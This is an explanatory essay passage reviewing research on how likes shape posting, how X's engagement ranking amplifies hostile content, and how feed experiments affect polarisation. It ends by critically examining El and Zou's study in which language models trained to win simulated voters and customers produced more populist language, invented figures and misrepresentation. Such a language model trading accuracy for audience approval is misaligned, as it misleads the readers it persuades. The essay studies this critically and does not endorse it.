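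A person can also overreact to a small difference, but a developer can choose how strongly a language model reacts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most practical training methods include a KL term. They need a penalty like this because a model that simply maximises its average reward has an incentive to give only the highest-scoring answer, however small the lead. The penalty opposes that incentive but doesn't remove it. In practice, the model's answers can be less varied than the formula implies. According to the theoretical analysis in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a model can't reproduce the ideal mixture of answers and β is small, training can push it towards a handful of answers that earn the reward.

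Dymetman points out that the same formula appears in statistical physics and control theory, and that researchers in several fields derived it independently. The shared formula is therefore not evidence that people and language models learn by the same mechanism.

AI training also differs from Konovalova and colleagues' model in where the scores come from. In their model, an author learns about a position only by posting there, and there is only one issue. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers on topics that nobody has rated. Suppose users preferred attacks in answers about pensions. The reward model might then give high scores to attacks in answers about schools and hospitals too, and training would encourage those attacks even though no user had asked for them. Or it might learn something narrower, such as giving high scores to short answers about pensions.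 The formula gives the final behaviour once the scores are fixed, but it can't show how the reward model will extend them to new topics.

Human commentators also generalise. Someone who finds that attacks do well in posts about pensions will probably try them in a post about schools. If followers react badly to that post, the commentator can correct the mistake. By contrast, a reward model's mistake about schools can persist through a whole training run unless the developer collects new ratings.

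### More posts or different posts

The best evidence that engagement changes people's behaviour concerns how often they post. Lindström and colleagues analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the gap between a user's posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when they had been receiving likes at a high rate than at a low one. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

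In these records, something else could affect both likes and posting, such as a holiday that gives people more and better photographs to post. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Halfway through, the researchers raised the number of likes for some people and lowered it for others. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. This supports the view that likes cause people to post more often, though the experiment tested memes in a short session rather than political posts over months.

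*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on Twitter itself, with 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter showed the posts of some randomly chosen users more often and more prominently, which on average brought them more engagement. Over the following two weeks, each additional reaction led users to spend an average of about 8.4 seconds more on Twitter. Users also wrote more tweets. Most users did not change their behaviour significantly, but the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more per reaction.

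Going viral may have a larger effect. Srinivasan (2023) used two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their rate of posting for a month.

None of this shows that likes change what people say. Still, more frequent posting could make a platform more hostile without anyone changing their tone. For example, two commentators might each post ten times a week, one writing only attacks and the other only explanations. If the attacks get more likes, and the gaps between the attacker's posts shrink by 18% as a result, the attacker will post about 12 times a week. Attacks then rise from 50% to 55% of their combined output.

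### Learning to express outrage

Brady and colleagues tested whether the feedback people receive on tweets expressing moral outrage changes what they post. They collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about the passenger whom United Airlines had removed from a plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified which tweets expressed outrage.

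The researchers tested whether people expressed more outrage after a day on which their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares. They adjusted for how often the person tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the previous week and the likes and shares their other tweets received. The last adjustment matters because people who get more feedback tweet more of everything. When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, the amount of outrage on their next day of tweeting rose by 2% to 3%, or roughly one extra outraged tweet for every 40 they would otherwise have written.

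The effect was stronger among people who had been tweeting for less time, as one would expect if long-standing users had already learned what their audience liked. For negative tweets in general, rather than outrage in particular, the effect was smaller among the Kavanaugh users and absent among the airline users.

People seemed to learn more reliably from success than from failure. In both samples, people expressed more outrage after their outrage had earned more feedback than their average over the previous week. They expressed less after it had earned less than usual only in the Kavanaugh sample. Brady and colleagues suggest that this may be because likes are easier to notice than missing likes. This fits the concern behind the dislike experiments, that people posting on most platforms see approval much more clearly than disapproval.

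Some people are always angrier than others, and adjusting for their outrage over the past week may not fully remove that difference. A scandal that lasts two days could also bring more likes for outrage on the first day and more outrage on the second. The result held when the researchers checked for events on particular days, but they still say these observations can't establish causation.

They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each, on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. In one group, three-quarters of these tweets expressed outrage, while the other group saw only neutral tweets. Each person then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and received likes after each choice. The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many likes as they could.

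In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average for everyone. The odds of choosing the outraged tweet rose by about 10% with each choice among people who had seen the neutral feed, and by about 4% among those who had seen the outraged one. The second group had less to learn, because their odds of picking the outraged tweet were already about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes.

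In the second experiment, participants earned more likes for whichever kind of tweet had dominated their feed. With each choice, the odds of choosing a neutral tweet rose by about 6% among people who had seen mostly neutral tweets, and the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 3% among those who had seen mostly outrage. So people who saw the neutral feed moved towards outrage in the first experiment, where it earned more likes, and away from it in the second, where neutral tweets did. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, but such opposite trends are hard to explain without the likes.

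These experiments show that people can learn from likes which kinds of posts an audience rewards. They don't show how much people want likes without being given an incentive, or how far they would suppress their own opinions to get them. The 2% to 3% figure from real Twitter is a better estimate of the effect's size in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of what causes the effect.

The Twitter users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after accounting for their own ideology, and their outrage depended less on recent feedback. They may have copied the people around them, or they may have already been angry and so chosen to follow other angry people.

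### What people post and what they believe

People might post a more extreme opinion without coming to hold it. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether feedback changes the opinions people give in private. The 229 participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. Some later gave an opinion on it in a laboratory, where they read two comments supposedly from other participants. The comments were both supportive, both critical, or one of each. Up to two weeks later, all the participants rated the statement again in an anonymous survey.

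The researchers expected support to strengthen people's opinions, criticism to weaken them and a mixture of the two to have no effect. But the mixture was followed by the largest average change, a fall in agreement of about 6 points. The changes after purely supportive and purely critical comments, about 3 and 4 points, were not statistically significant. The groups were small and differed somewhat in their initial opinions, so the surprising result for mixed comments may not be reliable. The experiment provides little evidence that a few approving comments make people believe what they said more strongly, and a laboratory session can't test whether years of likes would.

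### Do politicians follow their retweets?

Politicians have more reason than most people to care what an audience likes, and they have staff who can track it. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, analysed about 1.59 million tweets that members of national and regional parliaments in the United Kingdom, Spain and Greece posted in 2021. A classifier labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The politicians' average tone tended to be more negative in the period after negative tweets attracted a larger share of the retweets (a correlation of −0.32), and more positive after positive tweets did (0.30).

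Formentin interprets this as politicians adapting to their audiences. But the analysis used the retweets of the politicians as a group, even when it estimated how each individual responded, so it can't show that a politician learned from the reception of their own tweets. Bad news could also make politicians gloomier for several days and lead people to retweet the gloomiest tweets. Adding retweets to past tone improved predictions, but only compared with assuming that tone would stay exactly the same. Some of that improvement could come from tone drifting back towards its average after an unusual period.

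Even if the interpretation is right, feedback won't necessarily keep pushing politicians further in one direction. When Formentin put the estimated effects into a model in which tone and retweets influence each other, tone settled at a steady level.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *From Attention to Dialogue*, found that audience reactions may sometimes encourage contact with the other side. They studied posts by US state legislators on Twitter in 2020 and 2021, including about 82,000 that mentioned, replied to or retweeted someone from the other side. For each legislator, they compared how often these cross-party posts and other posts did better than the legislator's usual posts over the previous two weeks, then looked at what the legislator posted the following week.

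After cross-party posts had done relatively well, cross-party mentions rose by about 2.1% among Republican legislators and 1.3% among Democrats. Replies to the other party showed no reliable change. The style of cross-party posts also shifted slightly. Republicans used about 1% more language about causes and reasons in both replies and mentions. They also used more cautious wording and more positive emotion in mentions. Democrats used more cautious wording in replies and more positive emotion in mentions. Legislators in both parties used more opinionated language.

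Legislators may mention opponents in order to attack them, so more contact isn't necessarily friendlier. But Biswas and Lin found no increase in anger, anxiety or toxic language. This is surprising because uncivil replies to Democrats brought Republicans about 18% more engagement, though uncivil mentions brought legislators in both parties less engagement. If legislators had simply learned to repeat whatever attracted attention, one might expect Republican replies to have become ruder.

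But the study could easily have missed that kind of learning. Biswas and Lin measured how well all of a legislator's cross-party posts had done, without separating the reward for rude posts from the reward for polite ones. A legislator who wrote more insults after one went viral would look the same in the analysis as a legislator who did this with patient explanations. Brady and colleagues' approach was better suited to detecting such a difference because it tracked the feedback for outraged tweets in particular. Biswas and Lin also describe their results as associations and do not claim that engagement caused the changes. Something else, such as an election or a bipartisan bill, could make cross-party posts more popular one week and more common the next.

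## Experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Testing whether a recommender makes feeds more hostile is easier than testing whether authors learn from likes. If a platform offers both a ranked and an unranked feed, researchers can compare what the same person would have seen in each at the same moment.

### How predicted reactions become a feed

People on X write about 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. An engagement recommender gathers candidate posts and sorts them by a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions:

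$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_{a} w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, *a* is a type of reaction, *P* is its predicted probability and *w* is its weight.

X first released code for its current recommender on 20 January 2026, PPC Land reported. Its prediction model is adapted from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI. In an update dated 15 May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run from start to finish. X released the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian trade-press report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

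The table applies some of the August weights to the two posts about the pensions vote. The probabilities are invented and describe one reader.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance, explanation | Points | Chance, attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.050 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
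| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.004% | −0.009 |
| **Total** | | | **0.024** | | **0.049** |

The attack scores about twice as high as the explanation because of replies, although this reader is no more likely to like it. The explanation would rank first if X gave replies the same weight as likes, or if the reader's chance of clicking "not interested" on the attack were 12 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 10,000.

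The large negative weight on reports applies to the predicted chance that a particular reader will report the post, and on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those who made them, so a group can't suppress a post for everyone by reporting it together. Soon after X published the weights, some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added these clarifications the next day.

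X then lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and moves similar posts apart. Separate filters can hide some posts labelled as spam, insults, incitement to hatred or other problems from people who don't follow the author. An accusation that a party is robbing old people would probably pass these filters.

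The weights keep changing. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72 by about the start of December. This was a larger penalty than in August, but the weight for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so "not interested" now outweighed 79 likes instead of 86. The thread also describes a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity". If the thread is right, X suspects that a post people share much more than they like may be hostile.

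The experiments below took place between 2020 and 2024, so none of them tested these weights.

### The same people, with and without ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

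Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. If a tweet was political, they rated it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side. They also reported how it made them feel about each side. Since every person supplied both feeds, differences between the feeds can't come from differences in users' tastes.

The table gives each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

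| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Distance of tweets from the political centre | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger readers felt at political tweets | +0.37 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
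| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Ranking by engagement modestly increased hostility and one-sidedness, and increased anger much more. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets were similar, so the pattern isn't due only to readers taking offence at opponents.

The chronological feed only approximates Twitter without ranking. Users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the recommender, and authors may already have changed their writing to suit it. Both would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the ranking's total effect. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

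### What users said they wanted

To test whether the algorithm was giving people angry politics because they liked it, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one they had read. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so the feed that increased time spent was not the one users said they preferred for politics.

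The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, roughly twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking.

But it achieved this mostly by showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Asking readers what they wanted also reduced attacks on their own side, which they disliked, but left attacks on their opponents, which they didn't mind, at about the same level. The feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

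Many tweets had equal scores, and breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile, instead of at random, reduced hostility a great deal without making the feed more one-sided. But the pool of tweets was very small, and Twitter had picked about half of it for engagement. A recommender with millions of posts to choose from might find polite opponents whom the user would be glad to read.

Replies may explain part of the gap between reactions and wishes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The researchers asked them how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. For each person, they calculated the correlation between that person's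 values and the values expressed in various sets of posts. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the posts tended to express what the person cared about least.

Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the subset of those posts that X's ranking favoured did not.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
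| Favoured by X's ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but were much less selective about what they replied to. Replies made up under 7% of reactions, yet the formula that Twitter published in 2023 weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. In August 2026 the ratio was ten to one. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to conservative posts to argue with them, and that the ranking counts those replies as engagement and shows them more such posts.

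This is plausible but untested. The data on individual reactions come from only 149 people, and in a second study the ranking slightly favoured Republicans' values instead of slightly opposing them. A post can also mismatch a reader's values without being hostile, as a polite post about obedience and national security could for many Democrats.

If the explanation is right, it complicates the comparison with retweets. A retweet usually signals approval, so an author rewarded with retweets learns what supporters like. A recommender that counts replies can also learn what provokes opponents to reply.

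### Hostility gained visibility and politics lost it

Political posts are often hostile, so a ranking that favours either political or hostile posts may appear to favour both. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by reanalysing Milli and colleagues' data, examining accounts instead of single tweets.

Because most of the participants leaned left, the researchers matched each of the 188 on the right with a similar person on the left. For every account, they counted how many of these 376 people would have seen it in each feed. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Compared with the chronological feed, 40 fewer people would have seen the Associated Press in the ranked feed and 33 fewer would have seen the *New York Times*, while several right-wing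 commentators would each have been seen by more than 20 additional people.

The researchers then looked for what the accounts that benefited had in common, using 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each tweet as political or not and, separately, as stirring up conflict or not. The second label also covers tweets without insults, such as "Politician X is trying to destroy America", which could anger that politician's supporters and opponents alike.

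With the share of political tweets held constant, accounts with a larger share of agitating tweets tended to gain visibility in the ranked feed. Accounts with a larger share of political tweets tended to lose visibility when the share of agitating tweets was held constant. The analysis had to include both shares because they were correlated (0.61).

So the feed rewarded conflict, and it rewarded political content only when that content was combative. An account that patiently explained pension bills would have done worse than one that wrote about food. In a further comparison, right-leaning accounts that posted agitating tweets but relatively little politics gained the most.

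Right-leaning accounts gained the most overall, but they also agitated more and received more attention from Musk. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, though left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage. An account that Musk had replied to or retweeted reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than a similar account he had ignored.

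These are correlations, and other features of the accounts could explain some of them. For instance, tweets with external links lost visibility. The researchers adjusted for links but couldn't adjust for every difference between newspapers and provocateurs. The conflict label is also only moderately accurate. When one of the researchers checked it by hand on 200 tweets, its F1 score was 0.7 out of 1.

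### Opinions moved, but dislike of the other party did not

A more hostile feed may not change the people who read it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or chronological feed in summer 2023. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

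Before the study, about three-quarters of the participants used the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, switching the ranking on for some people and off for others.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Ranking switched on | Stayed ranked | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
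| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on moved opinions to the right. The change seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect, even though about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

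Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Users who newly saw the ranked feed began following conservative activists. Afterwards, a chronological feed for these users would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the ranking off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who accept the default, and react differently to the same posts.

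This experiment is compatible with the finding that political accounts lost visibility, if the penalty fell on those that weren't agitating. The ranking raised the share of political posts in the first 100 posts of each feed from 46.5% to 50.2%, but it cut posts by news organisations, the calmer part of the political content, from 27% of the feed to 11% and raised posts by political activists from 22% to 27%. However, Gauthier and colleagues did not measure hostility, and the two studies cover different months.

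### Changing only the hostile part

Turning a ranking on or off changes everything in the feed at once. In this case it also raised entertainment accounts' share of posts from 42% to 52%. If hostile posts make people dislike their opponents, an experiment that changes only those posts should be more likely to show it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X, without the company's involvement, during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published it in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days it moved these posts down in the feeds of some of the 1,256 volunteers and up in the feeds of others, while the control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

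Volunteers who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. These changes are small, but ten days is a short time, and the result is convincing because the two groups moved in opposite directions. People who saw more hostility also reported more anger and sadness.

Milli and colleagues point out that pushing hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. This is some evidence against the idea that platforms need hostility to keep people reacting, but it doesn't show what a company would lose if every user had such a feed.

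Users can also change their feeds themselves. In two experiments, a team that included Rathje and Van Bavel paid people to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers on Twitter. After a month, these participants reported about 23% less animosity towards the other party than a control group did, and some of the difference lasted for months. The participants knew which accounts they had unfollowed and could probably guess why, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. This is less of a problem when software reorders a feed without drawing attention to the change.

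Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds did not measurably change their political attitudes or their dislike of the other party. Reshares are Facebook's nearest equivalent to retweets. During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to remove them from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months. The volunteers saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news.

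### Why the experiments disagree

The results depend partly on the platform. X is unusually political, and in 2023 its ranking showed users more posts from activists and fewer from newspapers. Much of a Facebook feed comes from friends, relatives and groups. Taking out reshares removes some political attacks, but also much ordinary news and many nonpolitical posts.

Both experiments ran on X, so the platform can't explain why they got different results on dislike of the other party. The most likely reason is that the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues switched users to a feed that was somewhat more partisan and considerably more entertaining. A person on that feed might see a few more attacks among many more jokes, and end up feeling much the same about the other party. The timing may also have mattered,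 since Piccardi and colleagues ran theirs during a presidential campaign.

Ten days of re-ranking changed people's feelings but three months without reshares did not, so longer experiments don't always find larger effects. A short experiment may measure an initial reaction that would later fade. The effect of the unfollowing experiments lasted, which is evidence against this explanation, but those experiments also changed which accounts people followed.

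Whether an experiment adds or removes ranking also matters. The Facebook volunteers had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers altered it. So had the participants in another part of the same project, which replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and also found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such experiments start too late, after the ranking has already influenced whom people follow and what they think. They also found no effect when they switched the ranking off, which supports their argument. A null result from removing an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that adding it did no harm.

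None of these experiments changed what people were rewarded for posting. When a few thousand people get a different feed, politicians still receive likes and retweets from millions of others, so they have no reason to write differently. If ranking causes harm mainly by changing what people post, an experiment on individual readers will miss most of that harm.

### Reposting without a personalised ranking

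Social media may reward polarising content even without ranking posts by engagement. Retweets on Twitter already favoured one-sided sharing in 2014, when posts still appeared in chronological order. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a small simulated platform to test whether reposting and following are enough. Its users were language models, each playing an American with a political outlook and a background drawn from survey data. They could write posts, repost other users' posts and follow one another. No system predicted what each user would react to.

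The simulated users sorted themselves into partisan clusters. A few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts got slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg trace this to a loop between reacting and following. When a user reposts an emotional or partisan post, other users discover its author and some of them follow, which gives the author's next post a larger audience.

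They then tried six remedies, most of which helped only a little. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme accounts. A feed that favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

The simulation supports only the claim that polarising accounts can gain an advantage without an elaborate recommender. It still had some ranking, because posts from strangers were more likely to be shown if they had many reposts. A bigger weakness is that the users were language models, which were trained on a great deal of social media and may caricature partisans by reposting whatever a stereotypical Republican or Democrat would. On the real Twitter, ranking added hostility beyond what users would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow, so the recommender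 isn't harmless even if reposting alone is enough to favour polarising accounts.

### Selecting posts and writing them

In all the experiments on real platforms, the recommender could amplify attacks that users had posted but couldn't write new ones. This hardly limited it on X, because there are always attacks among the hundreds of millions of posts a day.

Training a language model on its own highest-scoring answers is also a kind of selection, but from a much smaller supply. It can favour an answer that attacks a party if users would react well to it, but only when the model has written such an answer.

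## Language models trained to win simulated audiences

Training a language model on its most popular answers requires an audience to choose them. Real audiences are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate them by having other language models play the voters, customers or users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this for campaign statements, social media posts and sales pitches. Training made most of the messages more popular with the simulated audience. In most cases it also increased the harmful content the researchers looked for.

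### Twenty voters and two campaign statements

The election task started from biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The social media task used the same numbers of news articles, and the sales task used the same numbers of Amazon product descriptions. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

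For each biography, the model wrote two short campaign statements, reasoning before each. It was told to make each statement as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 voters with different personalities, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each voter commented on the two statements and chose one. The voters' instructions described an election between two candidates, but both statements were about the same person.

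El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they fine-tuned the model on the statement that most voters chose, together with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. Training minimises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

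Here *a* is the biography, *m₁* and *m₂* are the two statements, *m* with the subscript "win" is the winner, and *tᵢ* is voter *i*'s comment. The quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning statement and to predict the comments. Setting λ to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning, and El and Zou set it to 1 for text feedback. The formula has no KL penalty, but each model went through the training examples only once, which limits how far it could move from the starting model.

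### More wins and more invented numbers

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the 1,024 test items. The table shows how often the simulated audience chose the trained model, so 50% means that training made no difference.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
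| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged whether each message contained certain kinds of harmful content. These are the shares of messages in which it found them:

| Content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
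|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language, elections | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation, elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation, social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts, social media | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Misrepresentation, sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

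"Disinformation" here means only numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source, as identified by GPT-4o. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. This test would miss a false accusation without a number in it, and would count a true figure as disinformation if the model had learned it elsewhere.

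Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers, so winning over this simulated audience didn't require inventing them. Llama had started with far more invented numbers than Qwen, but the two models had fairly similar amounts after text feedback.

### Gains and harms from different models

El and Zou's abstract describes the harms as relative increases, which can make small numbers sound large. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, represents a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

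The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. Below, gains are percentage points above an even split, and harms are relative increases.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm paired with it | Harm in the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | 12.5% more populism and 22.3% more disinformation (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 8.5% more populism and 26.2% more disinformation |
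| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of unsafe acts (Qwen, text feedback) | The same |
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% more misrepresentation |

Only the social media figures are correctly paired. The mismatch makes the harm look too great for populism and sales, and slightly too small for election disinformation. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference where El and Zou presented *Moloch's Bargain* in 2026, pairs the same figures in the same way.

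### How much more populist?

Populist language is the closest of these measures to polarising content. El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In their example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models wrote that the candidate was standing up to an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". This attacks the other side, but a statement could also count as populist for promising to fight for the people without mentioning an opponent. The candidates' biographies can also prompt such language. One includes a promise to fight regulations that are "crushing small businesses".

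The increase was modest, at about three percentage points for Qwen and one or two for Llama. One reason is that El and Zou's method can't change a model very much in one round. Suppose a share *p* of the model's statements are populist, and voters choose the populist statement with probability *q* when only one of the two is populist. If the two statements are independent, the populist share of the winners is:

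$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

Before training, 26.7% of Qwen's statements were populist. If voters had chosen a populist statement whenever one was available, only 46% of the winners would have been populist, and a model that copied the winners perfectly would have reached that level. Qwen reached 30.0% after rejection fine-tuning, as one would expect if voters chose the populist statement over a non-populist one 58% of the time. For Llama the figure is 54%. These estimates are rough because they assume perfect copying and that nothing else about the training affected the language. If a model's two statements about a candidate tended to be alike, fewer pairs would have offered a real choice, so the preference would have to be stronger to produce the same result.

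El and Zou repeated the experiments, replacing the audience's 20 personalities with brief profiles of age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by 22% to 25% in relative terms for Qwen and 14% to 17% for Llama. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The repeat also shows roughly how much these figures vary by chance. The untrained models had no information about who would read their statements, so they should have been about equally populist in both versions of the experiment. But untrained Llama scored 23.0% in one and 20.9% in the other, a difference about as large as the effect of training. Its social media disinformation rate was 7.8% in one version and 5.9% in the other, so much of its apparent improvement after training may have been chance. No single increase in populism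 is very convincing, but populism rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which is stronger evidence.

### No comparison with randomly chosen messages

The audience's choices may not have caused all of these changes. El and Zou compared each trained model only with the same model before training. They did not fine-tune a model on statements picked at random from the same pairs, which would have shown how much training on its own writing changes a model's language without any reward for winning. Text feedback adds another possible cause, because the model also learns to imitate comments written by GPT-4o-mini.

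After rejection fine-tuning, simulated customers liked Qwen's sales pitches no better than before, but the share of pitches with misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. An increase of about five pitches in a thousand might be chance. If it isn't, something other than success with customers caused it.

El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases. But each case includes only an untrained model and its two trained versions. If both trained versions are a little more successful and a little more harmful than the untrained model, the correlation will usually be high, whatever caused the harm.

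### Comments trained on real likes

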